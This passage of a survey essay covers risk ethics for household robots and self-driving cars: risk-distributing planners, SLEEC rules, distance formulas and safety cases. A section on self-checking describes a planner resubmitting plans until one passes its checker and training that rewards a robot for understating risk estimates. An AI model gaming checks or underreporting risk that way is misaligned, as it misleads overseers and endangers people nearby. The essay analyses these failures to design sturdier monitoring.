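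But these settings can produce far more harm in total. Thoma imagines a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Some drivers would stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would kill about 300 people instead of 200. A designer can't easily ignore those hundred deaths, since a single decision about the software settles all the cases. The drawback of letting the designer decide is that companies or governments would then control choices that individuals used to make.

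Users and designers do agree in some cases. If everyone sets their car to protect its own passengers, everyone may be worse off than under a shared rule, so even selfish drivers have a reason to accept that rule. In Thoma's examples, however, one person's choice doesn't affect the odds for anyone else, so a cautious user gains nothing by giving up her caution.

The conflict may be smaller for a machine that one person uses all the time. The woman drinks ten cups a day, so over a year her losses total 7,300 units with lukewarm tea and about 3,650 with hot tea. If she thinks about the whole year, she has much the same reason as the manufacturer to choose hot tea. This reasoning holds if scalds heal and their harms simply add up, but not for a risk of death, because hundreds of pleasant cups can't make up for dying.

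The manufacturer's argument also depends on Thoma's assumption that the accidents are independent. Suppose instead that the 1% is the chance of a software fault that affects every robot, so that either all 100,000 users are scalded or none are. The expected loss is still 100,000, but the manufacturer must now choose between a 1% chance of losing 10 million and a certain loss of 200,000. The woman with one cup faces the same kind of choice, and the manufacturer may well become as cautious as she is.

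Thoma concludes that any solution involves sacrifices, and she leaves the choice open. She also sets aside the separate problem that maximising expected value ignores how the risk is shared. If one of two people has to be harmed, picking one of them is no worse by that standard than tossing a coin, although the coin seems fairer.

### A planner that distributes risk

Cars redistribute risk all the time, for example by moving away from a lorry and closer to a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that redistributes risk explicitly. It generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user. It rates the harm from a collision on a scale from 0 to 1.

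The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, but not on age or sex. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more in a crash. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes 94% (1,500/1,590) of the total change in speed. The model also treats cyclists and pedestrians separately from people inside vehicles.

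The planner first sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind. This limit isn't absolute, because sometimes every path exceeds it. The planner then stops considering speed and comfort and minimises only the risk cost:

J<sub>risk</sub> = w<sub>B</sub>J<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>E</sub>J<sub>E</sub> + w<sub>M</sub>J<sub>M</sub> − w<sub>B</sub>J<sub>R</sub>

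The w's are weights, and each J stands for an ethical principle:

- J<sub>B</sub> is the average risk per road user, which favours the lowest overall risk.
- J<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which favours equal treatment.
- J<sub>M</sub> is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. It gives priority to the worst-off.
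- J<sub>R</sub> adds up each person's risk multiplied by their share of responsibility for it. Subtracting it makes the risk of somebody who is breaking traffic rules count for less. The share always stays below 1, so the planner never disregards anyone completely.

Here is how the first two terms might rank three ways of passing a cyclist, with invented risks in millionths and equal weights:

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Average | Difference | Sum |
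|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 2 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Wide | 8 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Far into the oncoming lane | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The average alone favours passing close, which leaves nearly all the risk with the cyclist. Adding the equality term corrects this, but if the other terms are the same for all three paths, the planner picks the last one, although both people would be safer on the second. With two road users and equal weights, the average and equality terms add up to 1.5 times the larger risk minus 0.5 times the smaller one, so the planner can lower this sum by increasing the risk to the safer person. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer could avoid it by discarding any path that is worse for everyone than another available path.

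Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which didn't consider risk. They ran each in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with the ethical principles weighted equally, and examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about the same risk as the selfish one, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. They still faced more risk than the car's passengers, because a collision hurts them more.

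The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because there were few of them and the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of the test. They don't propose final weights or a value for the maximum acceptable risk, because they think society should agree on these.

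### Risk from the other side of the windscreen

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) published a critical reply, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), their objection is that some principles were taken out of context and may directly conflict in some scenarios.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add the objection that the 2022 planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's information, when other people have different information. If the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its information may show that the gap is big enough, but the other driver is startled and may brake or swerve. They therefore built a planner that also estimates how uncertain others are about what the car will do next. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared three versions: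 an egoistic one that minimised the risk from the car's perspective, an altruistic one that minimised it from everyone else's, and a collective one that used the average.

Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut that of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put the car in considerable danger without making others consistently much safer than the collective version did. Taking other people's perspectives into account didn't always slow the car down. It merged into a narrow gap when others could easily predict its movements and waited for a wider one when they couldn't.

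These percentages describe modelled risk, not crashes. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage, and those drivers didn't react to the car. The results show that a small sacrifice by the car can help others considerably, but they don't show that a real car could detect when a driver had failed to see it.

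### Should the machine learn its own tolerance?

A robot could adopt the attitude to risk of the people it observes. The method by McPherson and colleagues already uses the way people move to estimate how much risk they tolerate. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* contrasts two models of the relationship between an AI agent and its user. Under the proxy model, the agent copies the user's attitude to risk, while under the off-the-shelf tool model, it is more like a product with limits built in by its developer.

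A robot that copies people's behaviour can adapt to how cautious each person is without asking them to put a number on it. But people's behaviour depends on how likely they think harm is, as well as on how much risk they tolerate. Suppose the boy's mother carries hot coffee past him because she thinks the chance of a spill is one in 10,000, but it is really one in 500. A robot that knows the true figure and assumes she does too will conclude that she accepts twenty times the risk she thought she was taking.

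Even a correct estimate of a person's risk tolerance applies only to the risks that person was taking. A man who rides a motorcycle without a helmet has shown how much risk he accepts for himself, but that doesn't permit his robot to be equally careless with his neighbours. Rethink Priorities argues that developers have duties too, because an agent that copies a reckless user may endanger other people.

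Alternatively, an accountable body could set the limit. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Risk acceptance*, whoever approves a robot's operation must accept its residual risk. Some regulators have clear criteria for this, while others rely on case-by-case justification. Much of the judgement still falls to developers. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a paper by Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues published by the robotaxi company Waymo, proposes criteria for judging the residual risk of a new deployment. A company that makes this judgement alone has a financial interest in the result.

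A public body might find more agreement than the Moral Machine results suggest. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how automated cars should distribute everyday traffic risks. Preferences were very similar across cultures, and in every country the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. These are still survey answers, but they concern small, shared risks rather than unavoidable deaths, so they are closer to what a planner needs.

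A machine can also adapt its behavior to its circumstances under a limit set from outside. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* turns quantitative acceptance criteria into constraints on a vehicle's decisions, taking into account its capabilities and the conditions around it. Similarly, the tea robot could keep updating its estimate of the chance of a spill and drive more slowly when the light is poor, while the acceptable number of spills stays fixed.

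In a household, it seems most defensible to let people choose their own risks but cap the risks they impose on others. The woman could ask for very hot tea, but this shouldn't raise the limit that applies when the robot passes the boy. His mother can accept some risks on his behalf, as parents do when they let a child climb a tree. Nobody in the household can accept risks for a stranger on the pavement, so the limit for a delivery robot has to come from a body accountable to the people the robot passes.

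## Can written rules replace learned norms, or set limits to them?

A public body that wants to cap the risk delivery robots impose on strangers has to write the cap down. Those strangers can then read it and object before anyone gets hurt. A manufacturer can test its robots against it, and a simple program can stop a robot that is about to exceed it. After an accident, investigators can check whether the robot obeyed the rule and whether the rule was any good. This is all harder with a learned norm, which nobody can read and which may change when somebody retrains the model.

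But written rules have gaps. The robot obeyed both of its requirements and still stopped with a steaming cup in front of the boy's eyes. Researchers have tried to write better rules for care robots and for cars.

### Rules with "unless" in them

SLEEC rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each one has a trigger, a response and any number of exceptions: when this happens, do that, unless something else is the case. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate them with a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. In ordinary words, three of its rules are:

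1. When it is time for a meal, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is busy. In that case, remind them later.
2. When the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
3. When the user is lying on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user doesn't agree. In that case, don't call for 4 minutes.

Ideally, a group that includes ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users writes such rules. They start from a principle, such as respect for the user's autonomy, and choose something observable to stand for it, such as whether the user agrees to a call. They then check whether the robot can detect this agreement, for example by recognising speech. If it can't, they have to add the ability or change the rule.

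All three rules look sensible, but the last two can conflict. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, rule 2 requires a call by the third minute, while rule 3 forbids one until the fourth. A set of tools called SLEEC-TK finds such conflicts automatically. It translates each rule into an exact description of the sequences of events it allows, including their timing. A program called a model checker then uses these descriptions to find pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together.

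A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, analyses all the rules together. Designers also specify what the robot must never do and what it must still be able to do, which in this case is to get help for somebody who has collapsed. The tool found that the robot could never get help for an unconscious person. Someone unconscious can't agree to a call, so rule 3 forbids it for four minutes, and no rule requires one afterwards.

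Calinescu and colleagues made two changes to rule 3. A refusal now counts only if the user is responsive, and it blocks a call for one minute instead of four. The shorter ban removes the conflict with the fire rule, but it also lets the robot call after a minute against the wishes of anyone who falls when there is no fire. An exception for fires would have changed less, and their description of the running robot does give fires priority. The tools can detect the conflict, but choosing between these repairs means deciding how much a refusal should count.

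The same tools can check a robot's design against the rules. In one example, engineers had let the robot finish fetching ingredients before it dealt with an emergency. The checker produced a sequence of events in which the robot called for help five minutes after a fall instead of four.

### Enforcing the rules on a running robot

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetes patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. They also built software to enforce them. One part turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the patient is asleep". Another determines which responses the rules require, and these override the robot's planned actions.

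In tests on 750 random combinations of conditions, the software chose the required response every time, taking 76 milliseconds on average. Doubling the number of clauses makes the rules take about four times as long to evaluate, but existing rule sets are small enough that this does not matter.

This is strong evidence that the software follows the rules, but much weaker evidence that the robot would treat patients well. The tests deliberately bypassed the robot's perception and fed the conditions directly to the software. If a rule depends on three conditions and the robot judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, it gets all three right only about 86% of the time. The interviews about the rules were with four academics who had all published on SLEEC methods, not with patients or nurses.

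Those interviews did show one advantage of written rules, because the academics could accept the same rule for different reasons. One thought the robot should withhold a patient's data when the patient hasn't consented because of a legal duty, and two thought it should do so out of respect for autonomy.

Readers can also agree on a rule without noticing that they understand it differently. One of the nine rules covers a patient who has stopped exercising:

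- After a minute's rest, the robot shows the next exercise,
- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages them,
- unless it has already done that, in which case it asks on its screen how they want to continue,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

In this software, an exception applies only if all the exceptions before it apply too. A patient who completes every repetition and then feels unwell triggers none of them, so the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot wouldn't mistake a lack of motivation for an injury, and they say that the robot's basic programming should deal with severe problems. In the language defined by Calinescu and colleagues, however, one true exception is enough to cancel the original response, even if the earlier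 exceptions are false. The same written rule could therefore end the session on one robot and continue it on another, though most patients would probably expect it to end.

De Sanctis and colleagues take their reading of the rules from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates the rules into classical logic so that standard software can reason about them. The paper also cautions that an ethical review of the entire system is still essential.

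### An exact formula for a safe distance

Cars offer a better chance of exact rules, because much of road safety depends on speeds and distances. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of them gives the minimum distance at which a car may follow another:

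d<sub>min</sub> = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)² / 2b<sub>r</sub> − v<sub>f</sub>² / 2b<sub>f</sub>

Here v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes a bad case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b<sub>f</sub>, while the rear car accelerates at rate a until its response time is over and then brakes at b<sub>r</sub> or harder. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

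Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car could accelerate at 3 m/s², and the front car could brake at 8 m/s². The calculation goes as follows:

- During its response time, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s.
- If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres to stop.
- The front car stops within 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

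The rear car therefore has to stay at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43 metres behind. If it brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it stops within 38.5 metres after its response time, and the minimum distance falls to 24 metres.

Anyone can check this arithmetic, and cars don't have to learn it from other drivers. But the formula doesn't determine whether to assume the rear car will brake at 4 or 6 m/s². If cars are 4.5 metres long and keep the minimum distance, one lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour with the longer gap needed at 4 m/s² and about 2,500 with the shorter gap allowed at 6 m/s². The shorter gap relies on harder braking, which is unpleasant for passengers and gives the driver behind less time to react.

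It also leaves less room for error. Suppose the car keeps the 24-metre gap, but the road is wet and it can brake at only 4 m/s². If everything else in the bad case is as assumed, it hits the stationary car in front at about 45 km/h. A cautious regulator could require the longer gap everywhere, or only in the rain. Either way, somebody has to make a social judgement about how much congestion to accept to prevent a rare crash. The formula makes that judgement easier to debate by reducing it to a few numbers.

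### Fixed limits with choices inside them

A designer could use written rules only as outer limits and leave the robot some freedom within them. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of the non-negotiable constraints set by law, regulation and safety requirements. Soft ethics concerns the remaining choices, where more than one option is defensible.

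Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation safety rules and airspace regulations are its hard limits. Within those limits, collecting more detailed data can mean disturbing wildlife or intruding on people's privacy. The right balance may differ between a nature reserve and a residential area, and between seasons.

Autili and colleagues argue that designers can't settle such choices in advance because of what they call ethical uncertainty. Designers don't know who will live near the drone's route or what those people will want. Some uncertainty remains even when people say what they want. If residents ask the drone to respect their privacy, that could reasonably mean taking no pictures of gardens, or taking only pictures too blurred to show faces. More facts about the drone wouldn't establish which reading is correct.

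They therefore want designers to specify how the system acquires, updates and enforces preferences, rather than the preferences themselves. They call these specifications meta-requirements. The tea robot might have to ask every adult in the household about hot drinks during its first week, ask again when somebody moves in, and let the boy's mother decide whatever concerns him. But that last requirement already settles her disagreement with the old woman about tea. Autili and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and say that deciding who takes part and how they are represented is also an ethical decision.

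When preferences conflict, they want the system to negotiate a compromise while it operates. Their paper is a research agenda with no concrete solution, so the complete hybrid has not been tested, but related systems show how negotiation might work.

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that guides people around a shopping centre. The robot is urgently taking Alice, who has a small child with her, to a bathroom when Bob, an elderly man, asks it to take him to the pharmacy. All users have ranked, from 1 to 5, how much priority various groups deserve. The rankings apply to everyone, so users can't simply put themselves first. Bob gave people with small children a 5 and elderly people a 4. By his own ranking, Alice's request is stronger, so the robot stays with her. It conducts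 the negotiation internally, so neither of them learns anything about the other.

In simulations with ten fictional users, all 90 negotiations ended as Reichert and colleagues had worked out by hand from the same rankings. This confirms that the program does what they intended, but not that Bob would accept the outcome. The scoring can also produce results that the users might not want, because the robot adds up the ranks of all the groups a person belongs to. Alice gave her highest rank, 5, to people with health conditions, a 4 to people with small children and a 3 to people who are anxious in crowds. An anxious parent of small children therefore scores 7 and goes ahead of someone with only a health condition, who scores 5.

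If the negotiation fails, the robot falls back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served. In *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), pairs of real robots negotiated over a shared resource on behalf of their users and agreed in slightly more than 73% of scenarios. If a household robot did no better, the rule its designer built in would settle about a quarter of the disputes.

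### Who draws the limits

Aviation's extensive written rules already set many of the drone's outer limits. No similar rules cover carrying tea through a living room, so the manufacturer would probably have to set most of the tea robot's limits itself.

The broad group that Calinescu and colleagues recommend would have more legitimacy, but its members might not agree. If they can't, the developers should cancel the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a good outcome because it keeps an unacceptable machine out of use. Cancelling over a disagreement also gives each side something close to a veto, so if the boy's mother and the old woman never agree about hot drinks, the woman has to keep carrying the kettle herself.

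Some limits look technical, so it can be easy to miss that somebody chose them. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) proposes an index for deciding when an agent monitoring an elderly person should stop following its routine. The index rises as the agent repeats its reminders, as the person responds more slowly or refuses more often, and as the person's estimated trust in the agent falls. In the paper's example, the index reaches 0.56 after five reminders. The agent carries on as usual under the default threshold of 0.6, but has to reconsider under the threshold of 0.4 suggested for life-critical uses.

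Testing can narrow the choice of threshold. In simulations, Almohammadi and colleagues found 0.8 unsafe. But choosing between 0.4 and 0.6 depends on whether a missed pill counts as life-critical, which may vary with the pill.

Someone must also be responsible for the limits after the robot goes into service. The enforcement software by De Sanctis and colleagues can load new rules while the robot is running, so an outdated limit doesn't have to stay until the next model comes out. However, anyone with access to this function could remove a limit that protects somebody else.

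### When a limit is wrong

Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances. Their tools found a rule that would have led the robot to abandon an unconscious person, but only because the designers had stated that the robot must be able to help people who collapse. The tools can't check rules against a purpose that nobody has stated. The approach of De Sanctis and colleagues has a similar limit. They count a robot's situation as ethically acceptable when it triggers no rule, on the assumption that the rules are complete. If the rules don't cover a situation, the robot could behave badly in it and still be counted as acceptable.

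A limit can also apply where it shouldn't. Suppose the tea robot may never bring an open hot drink within a metre of the boy. It is holding a full cup when he starts to pull at a tablecloth with a teapot on it. The robot could steady the teapot with its free arm, but that would bring the cup within a metre of him. Negotiation doesn't help, because it takes place within the limits.

The designer could let the robot break the limit in emergencies. In an invented example, emergencies occur on one trip in 10,000. The robot detects 90% of them, but it also wrongly detects one on 1% of ordinary trips. In a million trips, it would break the limit 90 times in real emergencies and about 10,000 times by mistake. If one in 500 of the needless approaches ended in a scald, the override would cause 20 scalds and prevent up to 90. If one in 50 did, it would cause 200.

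It isn't obvious that a robot should be free to break a limit, even when the limit is clearly wrong in a particular case. That depends on error rates that the manufacturer would have to measure. Until it does, the safer choice is probably to keep the limit and write better responses for the cases people can think of. For instance, the robot could put its cup on a high shelf before going to the teapot.

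### Words that need judgement

An exception such as "unless this prevents a greater harm" would cover the teapot and many cases that nobody has listed. Sermanet and colleagues' automatic amendments added an exception of this kind to a robot constitution. But the robot would then have to use a learned model to decide what counts as harm and which harm is greater. If the model rates frightening a child as less harmful than failing to serve hot tea, the written rule won't stop the robot from frightening the child. Very general terms can therefore make a rule depend on the learned judgement it was supposed to limit.

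Other terms also depend on learned models but require much less judgment. The revised fall rule requires the robot to find out whether the user is responsive. The robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use a neural network to detect an answer. Developers can test this with volunteers lying on the floor and publish the error rate. Agreement is harder to detect, because "leave me alone" might be a refusal or a sign of confusion after a blow to the head.

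Measurements leave the least room for interpretation, but they can be crude. The rehabilitation robot's software counts a room as too warm from 26 °C. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), a short paper that presents the same method without an experiment, gives the example of a firefighting drone. The drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, or fly home instead if a person is nearby. If a person is nearby and the temperature is above 35 °C, which the rule treats as evidence of a fire, the drone doesn't have to do either. This exception could apply on a hot summer afternoon when there is no fire.

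In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A room at 25 °C might then be "too warm" to a degree of 0.7, and the robot could weigh this against the patient's wish to keep the door closed. This avoids a sudden change of behaviour at 26 °C. But somebody still has to decide how quickly the degree rises with the temperature and how heavily to weigh warmth against privacy.

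For the tea robot, written rules seem most useful as limits on things it can measure and the family can check. For example, a rule could require that open cups hotter than 45 °C stay at least a metre from the boy. The robot could still use what it has learned about the household to choose the cup, the route and when to interrupt. It might wrongly conclude that the woman doesn't mind the toddler's beaker, but she can correct that the next time she asks for tea.

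## Who checks a risk analysis that the machine makes of itself?

If the tea robot chooses its own cup and route, something has to catch its bad choices. The simplest check is to show the plan to the same language model again and ask whether it is safe. This self-review helped Gemini 3 Pro in the kitchen tests by Farag and colleagues, because the model had information about the hazards that it had not used. But a review can't supply information the model doesn't have. If the model lacks the fact that tea in a closed flask can still scald hours later, it will leave the flask within the boy's reach and then approve the plan.

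### Errors that both copies miss

Suppose, with invented figures, that the planner makes a dangerous error in one plan out of 100 and a checker misses 1% of such errors. If the two fail independently, one plan in 10,000 is both dangerous and approved (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose the checker is a copy of the planner and misses half of the planner's errors because both copies lack the same information. One plan in 200 is then both dangerous and approved (0.01 × 0.5), fifty times as many. A third copy would hardly help, since it would lack the same information.

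A developer could measure the 1% correctly and still overlook this problem if people had invented the test errors. The developer has to test the checker on the planner's own mistakes. If the planner makes one error in 100 plans, 30,000 simulated plans would contain about 300 errors, and a checker that approved 150 of them would clearly share the planner's gaps. Finding the 300 errors would take the most work, because people would have to examine plans that both copies had approved.

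Even an independent checker is more likely to let a dangerous plan through if the planner can keep trying. If a planner submits 50 dangerous versions of a plan, and each has a separate 1% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 39%. This is a good reason to limit the number of repairs, as SafeGate does.

### A reason to report low risk

Training can also push the risk estimates down without the robot intending it. Suppose the robot earns one point for each cup it delivers and nothing when a high risk estimate makes it stop. Any change that lowers its estimates will then earn it more points, whether or not the trips have become safer.

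Penalising accidents may not deter the robot if accidents are rare. Suppose it earns 1 point for going ahead with a trip and loses 100 points per scald. With one scald in 2,000 trips, the average penalty is 0.05 points per trip, so the robot still gains 0.95 points by going ahead. The penalty would have to exceed 2,000 points per scald before the robot lost points on average.

A better approach is to train the risk estimator separately and score it only for accuracy. One way is to penalize it by the squared difference between its estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the robot bumps into somebody on 10% of trips, an estimate of 10% gets an average penalty of 0.09, and an estimate of 1% gets 0.098. The correct estimate gets the lowest average penalty. But for an event that happens once in 2,000 trips, the average penalties for the correct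 estimate and for an estimate of zero differ by less than 0.000001. Developers would need to score the estimator on something more frequent, such as how often the boy comes within reach of the cup.

### A hazard analysis of the hazard analyser

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried to make self-checking more systematic in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* They used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), safety researcher Nancy Leveson's method for finding ways accidents can happen even when every component works as designed.

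An analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a burn, and the hazards that could lead to them. The next step is to map who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, the analyst then considers four ways in which it could be unsafe, and writes a constraint to prevent each one. Carrying the tea might give these entries:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
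| The controller doesn't take it | The robot refuses, so the woman lifts the full kettle herself |
| The controller takes it in an unsafe way | The robot carries an open cup over the boy's head |
| The timing or order is wrong | The robot lets go before the woman has hold of the cup |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The robot halts with the steaming cup in front of the boy's eyes |

The method is thorough but tedious, so engineers have begun using language models for parts of it. In the tool by Tetteh and colleagues, a model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. An ordinary program then creates a blank for every combination of controller, action and type of failure, and the model has to fill in each blank or explain why it doesn't apply. With four types of failure, three controllers with four actions each would produce 48 blanks. The model can still fill them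 in badly. It can also leave a controller out of the control structure, such as the boy's mother with her phone, in which case the program creates no blanks for her.

Tetteh and colleagues then analyzed the tool itself. They found hazards such as unrecorded calls to the model, instructions that change between runs, reports issued with unresolved errors, and doctored system descriptions that steer the result. From these they derived eight governance rules and tied each to a piece of code. For example, the tool withholds the PDF report until its automatic checks find no errors or an engineer records a reason for overriding them.

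Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own description to see whether a model could recover these eight governance rules from the tool's design. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced text that matched all eight, while text from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini matched three. The team concludes that the model's capability is the limiting factor.

Other results from Tetteh and colleagues raise a serious worry that the pairs were just repeating the eight rules, since both had them in their instructions while they worked. Without any rules, the weaker pair matched six. The score also came from keyword searches, which reward length. Expanding the description from 227 to 490 words, without adding any components, raised the score from three to eight. An earlier run had suggested that stronger instructions steadily improved the score, but they report that this didn't happen again under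 fixed settings.

They have better evidence that a separate set of 21 rules for the analysis itself improves the model's answers. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad practice, such as inventing a safety standard, and graded the answers from 0 to 2. The 21 rules raised the average from 1.03 to 1.85. The average was 1.05 with a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest.

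A tool can check that its analysis has no blanks, that every constraint is specific enough to test, and that somebody can trace each result to its source. It is much harder for the tool to check whether it has identified the right hazards. On three conventional systems, including an infusion pump, five models averaged between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Without an outside reference, nobody can tell how many unsafe actions the shortest lists missed or how much of the longest lists was padding. Tetteh and colleagues did not have safety engineers score the analyses independently, and they say a qualified reviewer has to stay involved.

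### Checking that the approval still applies

An independent body certifies that a system complies with the rules, but its decision rests on assumptions that may later stop being true. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues suggested giving the machine the narrower job of monitoring whether it is still within the limits of its original approval. They call this self-certification, although they don't expect the machine to certify itself again after leaving those limits.

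The machine needs a self model, which describes its components and what they can currently do, and a safety model, which contains the limits and assumptions from the approval. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone that must report its status to its operator at least once a second. Its health monitor detects a damaged antenna and updates the self model. If the antenna can no longer receive but can still send, the drone can keep reporting and carry on. If the antenna can't send, a second monitor determines that the drone can no longer report and warns the program that makes the decisions. In the worst case, the drone makes an emergency landing.

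The tea robot's approval might assume a dry floor, loads under two kilograms and 20 camera images a second. If the rate falls to ten, the robot can detect the change and stop carrying hot drinks. This avoids much of the circularity because people set the limits and the robot only compares its condition with them. It is harder to detect a camera that still sends 20 images a second but has slipped out of alignment. Fisher and colleagues suggest comparing the data with what the self model expects, but this works only if the error makes the data look unusual.

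Their paper describes an architecture and works through the drone example, but it doesn't report an experiment. They expected engineers to write the monitors by hand at first, because extracting the limits automatically from a long, informal safety document would be very difficult.

### Guards that don't depend on the model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that designers should trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler ones. For instance, a drone with a learned controller can have a conventional navigation system that takes over if the drone leaves its permitted block of airspace. The navigation system doesn't need any information about why the controller went wrong.

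The tea robot could have a thermometer in its cup holder and a switch that detects whether the lid is closed. A short program could limit the robot's speed whenever the cup is hot and open. Engineers can examine every line of this program, and a gap in the language model's knowledge won't affect it. SafeGate's monitor is less independent, because a language model's hazard list determines which conditions go into the contract.

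Detecting people is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard is useless if it checks distances in a faulty picture of the world, and that nobody yet knows how to give strong assurance for learned perception. A laser scanner at shin height could stop the robot for any solid object without having to recognise a child. But it would stop for curtains and toy cars, and miss a boy leaning over the arm of the sofa. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar trade-off with automatic emergency brakes. A simple brake can prevent many forward collisions, but it doesn't cover other hazards, and the car's main system has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger it.

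The designer could instead add a second learned perception system with different sensors and training data. If each system missed a person once in 10,000 encounters and their failures were independent, both would miss the same person once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they argue that there is no feasible way to establish that the failures are independent. Some situations are hard for every system. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a self-driving taxi run by Cruise. The taxi dragged the victim several yards. Two teams that chose their training data separately could easily both have left out such a case.

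A second perception system is still worth having for the tea robot, because a laser works in the dark, when a camera may not. But it would be a mistake to multiply the two failure rates and put the result into the bow-tie diagram.

### A safety case with the objections left in

These safeguards need an argument that connects them to a claim about safety, and somebody has to try to refute it. Bloomfield and Rushby favour safety cases that go through this kind of adversarial examination. For the tea robot, an entry might look like this:

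- **Claim:** The robot keeps open hot drinks at least a metre from any child.
- **Evidence:** It did so on 10,000 trips in a test flat.
- **Objection:** The test used a dummy the height of a four-year-old, and a crawling baby would be below the scanner's beam.
- **Response:** The manufacturer lowers the scanner and repeats the test, or restricts the claim to homes without babies.

A later engineer may want to raise the scanner again to avoid false alarms from the rug. If the safety case includes the objection, the engineer can see which danger that change would bring back.

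Language models are more useful for raising objections than for approving plans, because engineers can dismiss a silly objection in a few minutes, while a wrong approval can injure somebody. The models will still miss objections that depend on information they lack, so engineers and carers have to add their own.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that meeting people's intentions is a requirement like any other, and that a system that meets it can still cause harm. For example, the woman wants her tea hot, but a robot that brings it hot may scald her. Khlaaf would therefore reject a manufacturer's argument that its robot is safe because it has learned the family's values. She wants risk assessment and oversight however good the intentions are. She also argues that assessors can't evaluate a general-purpose model without a defined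 use, because it has too many possible applications and risks. The safety case has to be about this robot carrying drinks in certain kinds of home, rather than about the language model inside it.

### How much testing is enough?

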